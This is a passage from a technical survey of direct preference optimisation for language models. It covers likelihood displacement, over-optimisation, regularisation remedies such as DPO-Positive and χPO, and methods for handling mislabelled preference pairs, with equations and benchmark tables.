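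After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on held-out prompts. The data did not reward compliance over refusal. But for more than 70% of the prompts both answers were refusals, so DPO was lowering the probability of one refusal relative to another, much like "No" and "Never". Training only on these pairs lowered the refusal rate, and so did training only on pairs of non-refusals.

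Razin and colleagues then compared some remedies. Adding a supervised loss on the preferred answers stopped their probability from falling. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores raised refusal rates further, and keeping up to 15% worked about as well. DPO on a separate set of answers with human labels also caused no displacement.

The comparison is not entirely fair to the supervised loss, because refusal rate was the only goal. The experiment did not measure helpfulness, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. Filtering also discards at least 85% of the data, which may do more harm in general training than it does here. The drop itself is still hard to dismiss. A mismatch between the data and the reference model cannot explain it, because the answers came from the models being trained, as the original DPO paper recommends.

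### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO can over-optimise even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models with about 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on TL;DR summarisation, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with different strengths of regularisation, and measured win rates with GPT-4 as the judge. As the policy moved away from the reference model, the win rate typically rose and then fell. The decline often began before the end of the first pass over the data.

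Zephyr, by contrast, performed best after three epochs. The task, data and benchmarks differed, so a number of epochs that is safe for one project may not be safe for another.

The mechanism also differs from that in RLHF, because DPO has no separate reward model that could score an answer too highly. If the policy gives a strange answer more probability than the reference model did, that answer has a high implicit reward by definition, and no step in training checks whether the answer is good enough to justify it.

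### Falls that are harmless or expected

A falling probability is not always a fault. Part of it follows from the definition of the forward KL divergence. For answers sampled from the reference model, the average log-ratio is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]=-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)\le 0$$

Any change in the policy therefore lowers the log probability of the reference model's typical answers. If SFT has just trained the reference model to imitate the preferred answers, those are its typical answers, and they should lose some probability as the policy improves. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) make this argument in *From $r$ to $Q^{\ast}$*. It explains a moderate average decline, but not why "No" should lose probability to "Yes".

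*Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and colleagues, 2024) reports that policies that give preferred answers a higher probability do not necessarily perform better and may perform worse. Policies that gave them a slightly lower probability tended to produce more varied output and generalise better.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured a related quantity, ranking accuracy: the share of pairs for which the policy gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one, without comparing either to the reference model. On the AlpacaFarm validation set, Zephyr and the 7-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model each reached only 42%. This is partly because people often prefer long answers, which have low probabilities, but averaging log-probabilities over tokens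 raised the figures only to 54% and 53%.

DPO's objective does not demand a perfect ranking. If a share $p$ of people prefer $y_w$, Chen and colleagues show that the ideal policy satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big(\frac{p}{1-p}\Big)^{1/\beta}$$

With 80% agreement and a beta of 0.1, the last factor is $4^{10}$, about a million. An ideal policy could therefore reverse almost any ranking error in the reference model, and for Zephyr the median estimate of the ideal accuracy was 99%. In practice, DPO rarely reverses these errors. If the rejected answer starts out ahead by 20 in log probability, the loss on the pair must fall below 0.127 before the preferred answer overtakes it, and by then the pair contributes much less to the gradient.

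Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while the policy was near the reference model, but moved in opposite directions once the policy was far from it. Keeping the preferred answers likely is therefore only an indirect way to improve the policy's output. Displacement matters most when few answers are acceptable. In a mathematics problem, almost any answer other than the preferred one is wrong, and Razin and colleagues suggest this is one reason several teams saw DPO damage mathematical reasoning. Open conversation allows many good replies, and DPO has often worked well there without any of the penalties below.

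### DPO-Positive

The earliest of these penalties punishes the fall directly. Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Smaug*, named after a family of models they trained with it. DPO-Positive changes the expression inside the logistic function:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPOP}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(m-\beta\lambda\max\Big(0,\;\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}\Big)\Big)\Big]$$

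The extra term is zero when the preferred answer is at least as likely as under the reference model. In the opening example, the preferred answer's log-probability has fallen by 10, so with $\lambda=5$ the expression becomes 1.5 − 0.1 × 5 × 10 = −3.5 and the loss rises to 3.53. While the penalty is active, the loss pushes the preferred answer up $1+\lambda$ times as strongly as it pushes the rejected one down.

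This adds one line of code. The training loop already has all the log probabilities, so the extra computation is negligible. The only new setting is $\lambda$.

Smaug's largest model, with 72 billion parameters, was the first open model to average more than 80% on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. That score reflects the whole training recipe, not just the penalty. Several of the benchmarks test reasoning or mathematics, where the penalty should help most, so the score is weaker evidence about conversation.

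The penalty grows as the preferred answer loses probability, but in theory a large enough fall in the rejected answer's probability can still offset it. With $\lambda=5$, a fall of 10 in the preferred answer's log-probability is more than offset once the rejected answer's log-probability has fallen by more than 60. The degenerate optima of plain DPO are therefore still optima with this penalty.

*DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same imbalance more mildly, by multiplying the rejected answer's log-ratio by a factor below 1. It reports that preferred answers become more likely, but the margin between preferred and rejected answers shrinks. This trade-off is unsurprising, since a weaker push against the rejected answer also puts less pressure on the policy to separate the two. In the paper's tests, the method did better than DPO on MT-Bench.

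### A supervised loss on preferred answers

A simpler remedy is to keep doing SFT during DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big]$$

Razin and colleagues show that on a single pair this adds $\lambda\lVert\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\rVert^2$ to the rate at which the preferred answer's log probability changes. The added term is never negative, but with a small $\lambda$ it may not outweigh the decline.

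The λ needed depends on β. In the opening example, the DPO loss falls by 0.492 while the preferred answer loses 10 in log probability, so the supervised term makes the total loss rise only if $\lambda$ is above 0.049. At the start of training, the gradient of the DPO loss with respect to each log probability has magnitude $\beta/2$, or 0.05 here. If $\lambda$ is well above that, the method becomes mostly SFT, and more so as the DPO gradient shrinks.

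Some implementations average the supervised loss over tokens instead of summing it. For an answer of 100 tokens, a coefficient $\lambda$ of 0.2 on the average is equivalent to 0.002 on the sum. Published values of $\lambda$ are therefore hard to compare without reading the code.

Meta used this term for Llama 3, with a coefficient of 0.2, to preserve the format of answers and stop the preferred ones from losing probability. Meta also excluded formatting tokens, such as the marker that ends an answer, from the DPO loss. These tokens appear in both answers, so the loss would raise and lower their probability at the same time, as it does for the shared words in the bag-of-words example.

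The supervised term looks like an improvised fix, but Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) derive it from a worst-case objective in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*. Imagine an adversary who chooses the reward function after seeing the policy. The adversary wants the policy to look bad in comparison with some baseline policy $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}$, but pays a price for contradicting the labels:

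$$\max_{\pi}\min_{r}\;\Big\{\mathcal{L}(r)+\eta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big)\Big\}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(r)$ is the usual reward-model loss and $\eta$ sets the adversary's strength. Under suitable conditions the order of the maximum and minimum does not matter, so one can first fix $r$ and find its best policy, $\pi_r$. The best achievable value of reward minus KL penalty is $\beta\log Z(x)$. The baseline's average reward, written in terms of $\pi_r$, is $\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}[\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})]+\beta\log Z(x)$. Subtracting cancels the partition function once more. Apart from a constant, what remains is

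$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi_r)-\eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\big[\log\pi_r(y\mid x)\big]$$

If the baseline is the distribution of preferred answers, this objective is exactly DPO plus the supervised loss, with $\lambda=\eta\beta$. Liu, Lu and colleagues prove that the resulting policy performs nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ pairs. The guarantee requires only *partial coverage*, meaning that the data need not cover every policy that training might consider. The proof assumes that the objective is optimized exactly, which may not happen with a large network.

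The term adds almost no computation, since training already computes $\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$. But it trains the model to imitate every preferred answer, even a poor one that only beat something worse, and if the label is wrong, it raises the probability of the worse answer. More SFT on preferred answers alone had lowered Zephyr's score. The term also doesn't prevent overconfidence, because the loss still falls as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero.

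### Pessimistic DPO and the forward KL penalty

Fisch and colleagues add a forward KL penalty instead:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pDPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\big]$$

The previous derivation also explains this term. With the reference model as the baseline, the extra loss is the average of $-\log\pi_\theta$ over the reference model's answers, which differs from the forward KL only by a constant. So the two penalties guard against the same adversary but use different baseline policies.

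Fisch and colleagues describe the adversary as choosing from a set of plausible rewards, those whose DPO loss is within some tolerance of the minimum. This set contains both finite and infinite rewards, because the loss hardly improves beyond a certain margin. Among the matching policies, the penalty selects the one closest to the reference model in forward KL.

Their general theorem also states this for a finite list of reward functions, where it is not true in general. Suppose the reference model gives two answers, A and B, 50% each. One reward function favours A by 1 and the other favours B by 1. Staying at 50/50 has a worst-case value of zero, but the policy selected according to the theorem would favour A or B and have a negative worst case. Exchanging the maximum and minimum requires a set of reward functions that also contains the averages of its members. The set of rewards with a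 near-minimal DPO loss meets this requirement if the policy is flexible enough, so the problem does not affect pessimistic DPO itself.

Proposition 5 shows that the penalty gives DPO a finite optimum. It approximates the forward KL with the answers in the pairs, which adds $-\gamma(\log\pi_\theta(y_w)+\log\pi_\theta(y_l))$ for each pair. Hold the preferred answer fixed and vary the rejected one. Lowering its log probability reduces the DPO loss at a rate of $\beta\sigma(-m)$ and raises the penalty at a rate of $\gamma$. The two balance when $\sigma(-m)=\gamma/\beta$. Writing $\alpha=\beta/\gamma$, this means

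$$m=\log(\alpha-1)$$

With a beta of 0.1 and a gamma of 0.01, $\alpha$ is 10 and the margin stops at log 9, or 2.20. Conservative DPO with a flip rate of 0.1 stops at the same margin, but unlike conservative DPO, the penalty also pushes up the probability of the preferred answer. The proposition requires only that $\alpha$ be above 1, but between 1 and 2 the target margin is negative and the optimum favours the rejected answer, so gamma must stay below half of beta.

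The answers in the pairs are a good substitute for the reference model's answers only if the reference model wrote them. Fisch and colleagues got slightly better results by sampling from the reference model. One can generate these samples once, before training, so the training loop needs no generation, but each step then processes a third text alongside the two in the pair. This adds roughly 50% to the computation if all three texts are equally long and each pair gets one extra sample. The only new setting is gamma, which Fisch and colleagues raised from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-2}$ during training. They later found with a related method that a constant value worked about as well.

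The penalty reduced the drop in probability for both preferred and rejected answers, even though it never used those answers directly. However, it brought no benefit over distilling a reward model in the tests.

The forward KL penalty and the supervised loss can favour different policies. Of the two policies with a margin of 5 described earlier, the first puts nearly all its probability on the preferred answer and the second puts 99.9% on unjudged answers. The supervised loss is lower for the first. The forward KL is about 15 for the first, if it leaves one part in a million for the unjudged answers, and 5.7 for the second, so the penalty favours the policy that hardly ever gives the preferred answer. This is reasonable if the reference model's usual answers are good, but a handicap if the aim is to replace them.

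### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the ordinary KL penalty is too weak when data are limited. Their method, χPO, adds the chi-squared divergence to the RLHF objective:

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[\Big(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-1\Big)^2\Big]$$

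An answer that becomes 1,000 times as likely adds only 6.9 to the logarithm inside the KL, but the chi-squared divergence squares the ratio itself. Solving the new objective for the reward, as in the derivation of DPO, gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\phi\Big(\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big)+\text{a term for the prompt},\qquad \phi(z)=z+\log z$$

The term that depends only on the prompt cancels when two answers are compared, as before. χPO is therefore DPO with $\phi$ in place of the logarithm, plus a limit on the size of the margin.

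The effect is large when an answer gains probability. With 80% agreement and a beta of 0.1, DPO reaches the right margin only when the ratio of A's probability to B's is about a million times its value under the reference model. If B's probability stays the same, χPO reaches that margin when A is about 12 times as likely as under the reference model.

The guarantee depends on a coverage coefficient, $C=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}[\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)]$, where $\pi^*$ is any policy chosen for comparison. With a suitable beta, χPO's reward falls short of that policy's by order $\sqrt{C/n}$, apart from factors for the range of rewards and the size of the policy class. Only $\pi^*$ has to be well covered, whereas the corresponding analysis of DPO needs good coverage of every policy in the class, including bad ones. The proof assumes that the reference model wrote the answers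 and that the class contains the optimal policy. The best beta also depends on $C$, which is unknown in practice.

χPO changes about one line of DPO's code and requires no extra network or text to process. It adds a setting for the margin limit, and exponentiating log-ratios can overflow for long answers unless the code limits the log-ratios too. In a small summarisation test, χPO's win rate held up better than DPO's when training ran for more epochs or used a smaller beta.

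### The opening example under each loss

The losses behave quite differently on the opening pair. A policy could reach the same gap of 15 either by lowering the preferred answer to −60 and the rejected one to −75, or by raising the preferred answer to −45 and lowering the rejected one to −60. In the table, beta is 0.1, the supervised loss is a sum over tokens, and the forward KL is approximated with the answers in the pair, as in Proposition 5. The χPO row leaves out the margin limit.

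| Loss | Start (−50, −50) | Both fall (−60, −75) | Preferred rises (−45, −60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| DPO-Positive, $\lambda=5$ | 0.69 | 3.53 | 0.20 |
| DPO with supervised loss, $\lambda=0.1$ | 5.69 | 6.20 | 4.70 |
| Pessimistic DPO, $\gamma=0.02$ | 2.69 | 2.90 | 2.30 |
| χPO | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

DPO-Positive, the supervised loss and the forward KL penalty all give the double fall a higher loss than no training. The last two do so only because their coefficients are large enough. With a gamma of 0.01, for example, the double fall would reduce the pessimistic loss from 1.69 to 1.55.

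χPO does not penalise the double fall at all. Both answers have become far less likely than under the reference model, and for small ratios $\phi$ is almost identical to the logarithm. Its protection comes from the answers that gain the lost probability. If they appear in the data, $\phi$ gives them an enormous implicit reward, which the labels can contradict. If they never appear, the loss cannot detect them. For a model that must keep refusing unsafe requests, where the pairs are mostly two refusals and the harmful answer is absent, a term that holds up the preferred answer addresses the failure more directly.

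## April 2024 onwards: weighting, dropping and relabelling individual pairs

A policy that has learned from thousands of correct pairs will often rank two responses in the opposite order to a wrong label. Corrections that assume one flip rate for all pairs ignore this. From April 2024, several methods used a large negative margin, and therefore a high DPO loss, as a sign that a pair may be mislabelled. They then drop the pair, reduce its weight or reverse its label. Most of them need only numbers that DPO already computes. But the loss is just as high when the label is right and the policy is wrong, and the policy has most to learn from those pairs.

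### One reversed pair in a batch of eight

Late in training, a batch might contain eight pairs, seven of which the policy ranks as labelled, each with a margin of 3. The eighth has a reversed label and a margin of −3. DPO gives each of the seven a weight of 0.047 and the eighth a weight of 0.953. If the pairs' gradients are about equally long before weighting, the eighth supplies 74% of the total length after weighting. If all eight pairs also train the same skill, the reversed pair pushes the policy in the wrong direction with a weight of 0.95, against a combined 0.33 from the seven correct pairs.

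Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CompassDPO*, call this *gradient dominance*. Their method, named winsorized DPO in an earlier version, caps the highest losses in each batch. (To winsorize data is to replace extreme values with less extreme ones.) Let $\ell_{70}$ be the loss that 70% of the batch falls below. A pair with a loss $\ell$ above this threshold gets the loss

$$\ell_{\mathrm{cap}}=(1-\lambda)\,\ell+\lambda\,\ell_{70}$$

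In the example, the threshold is 0.049. With $\lambda$ at 0.8, the reversed pair's loss falls from 3.05 to 0.65 and its weight from 0.953 to 0.191. It then supplies 36% of the gradient, less than the seven correctly labelled pairs, whose weights total 0.33. A $\lambda$ of 1 would remove the reversed pair's gradient entirely. CompassDPO sets each pair's $\lambda$ according to how far its loss exceeds the threshold, and caps more strongly when the batch contains many negative or small margins.

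Before the cap, CompassDPO mixes in the loss of the reversed label, $(1-w)\,\ell(m)+w\,\ell(-m)$. This is conservative DPO with the flip rate replaced by $w$, which is zero for most pairs. The largest $w$ goes to the pairs whose loss would fall most if their labels were reversed. Since $\ell(m)-\ell(-m)=-m$, these are the pairs with the most negative margins. For the eighth pair, a $w$ of 1 changes a push of 0.953 towards the label into a push of 0.047 against it.

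Liu, Yang and colleagues tested the method on PKU-SafeRLHF, a data set with about 27,000 training pairs labelled for safety. They trained Pythia-2.8B with up to 30% of the labels reversed and used GPT-4.1 mini to judge the answers. The strongest competing method was Dr. DPO, which also reduces the weight of high-loss pairs.

| Win rate (%) by share of labels reversed | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
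| DPO | 44.2 | 45.1 | 43.2 | 41.8 |
| rDPO | 46.5 | 46.3 | 44.1 | 43.0 |
| Dr. DPO | 57.4 | 56.6 | 54.8 | 52.9 |
| CompassDPO | 59.9 | 58.2 | 56.5 | 55.1 |

With 30% of labels reversed, CompassDPO beat DPO by 13.3 points and Dr. DPO by 2.2. One safety classifier marked 22% of CompassDPO's answers as unsafe, against 32% for Dr. DPO and 69% for DPO. However, CompassDPO's lead over DPO was larger, at 15.7 points, with no labels reversed, and its score fell slightly more than Dr. DPO's between 0% and 30%. The method works better on this data set, but the table doesn't show that it is less sensitive to reversed labels. Liu, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it does nothing specific to prevent the model from refusing harmless requests. Such refusals would also lower the share of unsafe answers.

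When they tested the two mechanisms separately, the cap helped more than the mixing.

### Dropping the pairs with the highest loss

ROPO, the method of Liang and colleagues, removes suspect pairs instead. It gives each of $N$ pairs a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 and minimises over the weights as well as the policy:

$$\min_{\theta,\,w}\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,\ell_i\qquad\text{with}\qquad\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i=(1-s)N$$

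For a fixed policy, the best weights are 0 for the share $s$ of pairs with the highest loss and 1 for the rest. ROPO therefore alternates between training the policy and dropping the highest-loss pairs, with $s$ set to 20% in the main experiments.

It also changes the loss used for training to

$$\ell_{\mathrm{ROPO}}=\frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\big[\ell(m)+\alpha\,\sigma(-m)\big]$$

The second term is the sigmoid loss that SymPO later used alone. With $\alpha$ at 14, the usual value, ROPO's weight is highest for pairs the policy is unsure about and falls towards 0.25 for pairs that strongly contradict the policy. In the batch of eight, the reversed pair would supply 25% of the gradient even before any filtering.

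Liang and colleagues argue that this loss separates wrong labels from right ones better than DPO's does. Yet both losses fall whenever the margin rises, so for any given policy they rank the pairs in the same order and would drop the same 20%. Any advantage must therefore come from training a different policy, and there is some evidence that it does. With Llama-2-7B on TL;DR summarisation, 60% of the pairs with the highest ROPO losses had reversed labels, against about 34% under DPO. Under DPO, the gap in loss between right and wrong labels also narrowed during training, as one would expect if the policy was memorising the labels.

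Dropping a pair also loses its prompt. Liang and colleagues give the example of a prompt meant to teach a model to avoid occupational discrimination, which ROPO might discard because the pair was mislabelled. To compensate, the policy writes several new answers to each dropped prompt. ROPO pairs each new answer with each of the two original ones, labels the original as better, and adds the pair with the lowest loss to the data. This step needs no outside model, but the policy has to generate text during training.

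They tested each part by training Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, with GPT-4 comparing its answers to those of an older OpenAI model.

| Win rate (%) by share of labels reversed | 0% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6 | 86.2 | 82.7 |
| ROPO's loss only | 89.2 | 87.6 | 86.3 |
| With filtering | 89.4 | 88.2 | 88.1 |
| With filtering and new answers | 91.1 | 88.6 | 87.7 |

With 40% of the pairs reversed, the full ROPO method beat DPO by 5.0 points and the strongest baseline, rDPO, by 4.5. Liang and colleagues call filtering the most effective part, but at this noise level the new loss added 3.7 points and filtering only 1.7. A simple change to the loss, without dropping pairs or generating answers, gave most of the improvement. Without the generated answers, ROPO did slightly worse than DPO on the unreversed data.

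On TL;DR the gains were much larger. With Mistral-7B and 40% of labels reversed, ROPO won 75.8% of comparisons, rDPO 52.6% and DPO 49.6%. But ROPO was already 16 points ahead of DPO with no labels reversed, and with Llama-2-7B its win rate was about the same at 40% as at 0%. Natural errors in the data could explain the lead at 0%, as Liang and colleagues suggest. The added pairs could also explain it, because they train the policy to prefer the data set's summaries to its own, and GPT-4 then compares the policy's summaries with summaries from the same data set.

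*Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) scores the data with a trained reward model at the start of each epoch and discards a pair if its preferred answer scores below what the policy itself writes. The method needs a reward model and generated answers in addition to the preference data, and it removes poor answers whether or not their labels are right.

RAPPO needs neither. Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Keep the Best, Forget the Rest*, split each batch by whether the reference model agrees with the label. A pair becomes a candidate for removal if

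$$\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\le t$$

where the threshold $t$ is usually 1. RAPPO then drops the $k$ candidates with the highest loss. In a text-generation test with 32 pairs per batch, the average reward was 1.55 for DPO, 1.66 when dropping one pair, 1.68 when dropping two or four, and 1.64 when dropping eight, according to Zhu, Shi and colleagues. Toxic output fell from 6.3% to 2.3% with four pairs dropped.

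They call these pairs ambiguous but do not claim that the labels are wrong. The test for removal is crude, since a preferred answer can fail it just by being longer. RAPPO also assumes that pairs the reference model gets wrong hinder training, but the purpose of training is to correct the reference model.

### Estimating whether a label is right

Instead of a fixed share to drop, RE-PO estimates the chance that each label is right. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, adapt a method from 1979 for combining the reports of unreliable observers. Let $\eta$ be an annotator's reliability, the share of their labels that are correct. For DPO's loss, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a label with margin $m$ is right:

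$$w=\frac{\eta\,\sigma(m)}{\eta\,\sigma(m)+(1-\eta)\,\sigma(-m)}$$

Training then minimises $w\,\ell(m)+(1-w)\,\ell(-m)$, with $w$ held fixed for that step. The annotator's reliability moves towards the average $w$ of their labels in the batch, so nobody has to supply a flip rate. In the batch of eight, the reversed pair gets a $w$ of 0.31 if its annotator has a reliability of 0.9.

The pair's weight in the gradient is $w-\sigma(m)$. The table compares it with the weights under DPO and ROPO's loss. ROPO's weights are scaled to peak at 1, so only the pattern along each row matters.

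| Margin | 3 | 0 | −3 | −6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| ROPO's loss, $\alpha=14$ | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| RE-PO, $\eta=0.9$ | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.02 |

Cao and colleagues write that for a wrong label the loss reverses direction and pushes towards the true preference. With DPO's loss, this cannot happen while the annotator is right more than half the time, because $w$ is then always larger than $\sigma(m)$. RE-PO ignores labels that it gives a very low probability of being correct, but it doesn't reverse them. It has the same gradient as the third loss that Ray Chowdhury and colleagues proposed but didn't test, with $1-\eta$ as the flip rate, so RE-PO is partly a test of that loss.

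It also adds new evidence when the data include who labelled each pair. If an annotator's reliability has fallen to 0.6, the same label at a margin of −3 has a weight of 0.02 instead of 0.26. This evidence comes from the annotator's other labels, so the weight doesn't depend only on the policy's margin for that pair.

Cao and colleagues prove that the reliability estimates converge to the true values if the policy's probabilities already match people's true preferences. But a real policy may memorise its training labels, as Zephyr did. Every margin is then large and positive, every $w$ is close to 1, and RE-PO becomes ordinary DPO. Cao and colleagues report gains of up to 7.0 points on AlpacaEval 2 when they add RE-PO to DPO and three other losses.

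PLC-DPO can reverse a label. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, also allow for a third possibility, that neither answer is clearly better. They first standardise the margin, $z=(m-\mu)/s$, where $\mu$ and $s$ are running estimates of its mean and standard deviation. Three scores then compete:

$$\text{clean: } a_1+\frac{z}{\tau_1}\qquad\text{flipped: } a_2-\frac{z}{\tau_1}\qquad\text{tie: } a_3-\frac{|z|}{\tau_2}$$

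The constants $a_1,a_2,a_3$ are starting preferences, and the two temperatures control how sharply the evidence counts. A softmax turns the scores into weights $q$ for the three cases, and the loss is

$$q_{\mathrm{clean}}\,\ell(m)+q_{\mathrm{flip}}\,\ell(-m)+q_{\mathrm{tie}}\log\big(1+e^{|m|}\big)$$

The last term is smallest at a margin of zero, so it pushes the two answers' scores together. PLC-DPO blends this loss with plain DPO, and the blend contains more of this loss when one of the three weights is clearly the largest.

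For the batch of eight, the mean margin is 2.25 and the standard deviation is 1.98, so the reversed pair has a $z$ of −2.6. With equal starting preferences and both temperatures at 1, its flip weight is 99%. The resulting update against the label has a weight of only about 0.04, because the policy already prefers the other answer. Relabelling such a pair mostly reinforces that preference, so the main benefit is removing the wrong label's effect on training.

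Because PLC-DPO standardises the margin, it can treat a pair as flipped even when the policy agrees with the label. For example, a pair with a margin of 1 in this batch has a $z$ of −0.6, so PLC-DPO gives most of its weight to "flipped". It does the same to any pair far enough below average, however few labels are wrong. The tie score, however, can never be the largest of the three when the starting preferences are equal.

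Cho and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on UltraFeedback with 5% to 30% of labels reversed. For the 80 Vicuna questions, they used a separate reward model to compare its answers with those of a DPO model trained on unreversed labels.

| Win rate against DPO on unreversed labels (%) | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rDPO | 49.4 | 46.9 | 35.0 | 26.9 |
| RE-PO | 46.9 | 48.1 | 40.6 | 38.8 |
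| ROPO | 55.6 | 55.0 | 65.0 | 56.9 |
| PLC-DPO | 66.9 | 65.6 | 71.3 | 61.9 |

With 30% of labels reversed, PLC-DPO still beat DPO trained on unreversed labels and led ROPO by 5 points. With 80 questions, each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, which may be why both methods seem to improve as reversals rise from 10% to 20%. The ranking has firmer support from a broader comparison over 57 combinations of data set, model and benchmark. PLC-DPO averaged 60.5% against DPO, and the next-best method, rDPO, averaged 55.5%. RE-PO averaged 49.2%, which doesn't match the gains in its own paper. ROPO averaged 59.6% on UltraFeedback but only 46.7% overall, with a worst result of 12.7%.

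The results also depend on the judge. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged 200 AlpacaEval 2 answers from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, PLC-DPO won 56.75% and ROPO 56.5%.

### Weighting tokens

A preferred answer can contain a mistake, and a rejected one can contain correct reasoning. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, therefore weight single tokens. PORT ranks the probabilities of all the tokens in a batch from 0 to 1. Let $F_{w,t}$ and $F_{l,t}$ be the ranks of the $t$-th tokens of the preferred and rejected answers. The difference between their log-ratios gets the weight

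$$w_t=\gamma\,\exp\big(-\rho\,(F_{l,t}-F_{w,t})\big)$$

before DPO adds the tokens up. A rejected token that the policy finds much more likely than the preferred token at the same position thus counts as a sign of a wrong label. (A figure caption in the paper omits the minus sign, which would favour these tokens instead.)

With the published settings, $\gamma=1.5$ and $\rho=0.3$, every weight lies between 1.11 and 2.02, so even the most suspect token counts for more than in plain DPO. The method therefore resembles DPO with a beta about 50% higher, which may account for some of its gains. It also pairs tokens by position, which is fairly arbitrary once the two answers have diverged.

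In the theory behind PORT, a token should get a smaller weight when both its risk of a flip and its gradient are large. The rank difference is a substitute for these quantities that takes little compute. Its correlation with them was 0.45 over 8,752 tokens, so it accounts for about a fifth of the variation.

Zhu, Wei and colleagues reversed 30% of the labels in AlpacaFarm and trained each model with three random seeds. For Llama-2-7B, PORT's win rate was 67.6%, compared with 56.8% for DPO and 64.8% for the strongest baseline, which selects pairs during training. For Qwen3-4B, the same baseline scored 53.8%, PORT 53.6% and DPO 46.3%. On Anthropic's conversations, PORT's lead over DPO grew from 9.2 points with 20% of labels reversed to 12.5 points with 40%.

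### What each method needs

| Method | Generated answers | Outside reward model | Main new settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompassDPO | No | No | Mixing budget, warm-up, loss threshold, limits on the cap |
| ROPO | Yes, to replace dropped pairs | No | Share dropped, $\alpha$, number of new answers |
| Filtered DPO | Yes | Yes | Those of the reward model |
| RAPPO | No | No | Pairs dropped per batch, threshold |
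| RE-PO | No | No | Starting reliability, speed of its update |
| PLC-DPO | No | No | Two temperatures, strength and confidence of correction, plus a schedule |
| PORT | No | No | $\gamma$ and $\rho$ |

Five of the seven methods keep DPO's fixed data set and train no second network. CompassDPO and PLC-DPO barely meet the condition on new settings, although both papers use fixed defaults and CompassDPO's results changed little over a wide range of values. RE-PO works best with a record of who labelled each pair, which many public data sets lack.

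### Hard pairs look like wrong ones

Now suppose the eighth pair in the batch is labelled correctly, but the policy ranks it wrongly because it concerns a rare subject. The margin is still −3 and the loss is still 3.05, so capping, dropping and relabelling all treat the pair exactly as before. This time they suppress the one pair that could have corrected the policy.

How often this happens depends on how accurate the policy is. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong, at random. If the policy ranks 95% of pairs correctly, about two-thirds of the labels that disagree with its ranking are wrong. If it ranks 80% correctly, more than two-thirds of those labels are right. On a subject where it ranks pairs no better than chance, 90% are right. Disagreement with the policy is therefore least reliable as a sign of a wrong label on the subjects where the policy is least accurate.

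The experiments show signs of this confusion. Of the pairs with the highest ROPO losses, 40% still had their original labels, although some of those labels may have been wrong. When Cho and colleagues reversed 5% of labels for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, PLC-DPO assigned 26.5% of its cumulative weight to "flipped". With 20% reversed, a reversed pair had a higher flip weight than an unreversed one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Zhu, Wei and colleagues found that PORT learned fastest from pairs that the initial model already ranked clearly and slowest from ambiguous ones. They present this as a success, but a reward model agreed with the labels of 59% of the pairs in the slower group.

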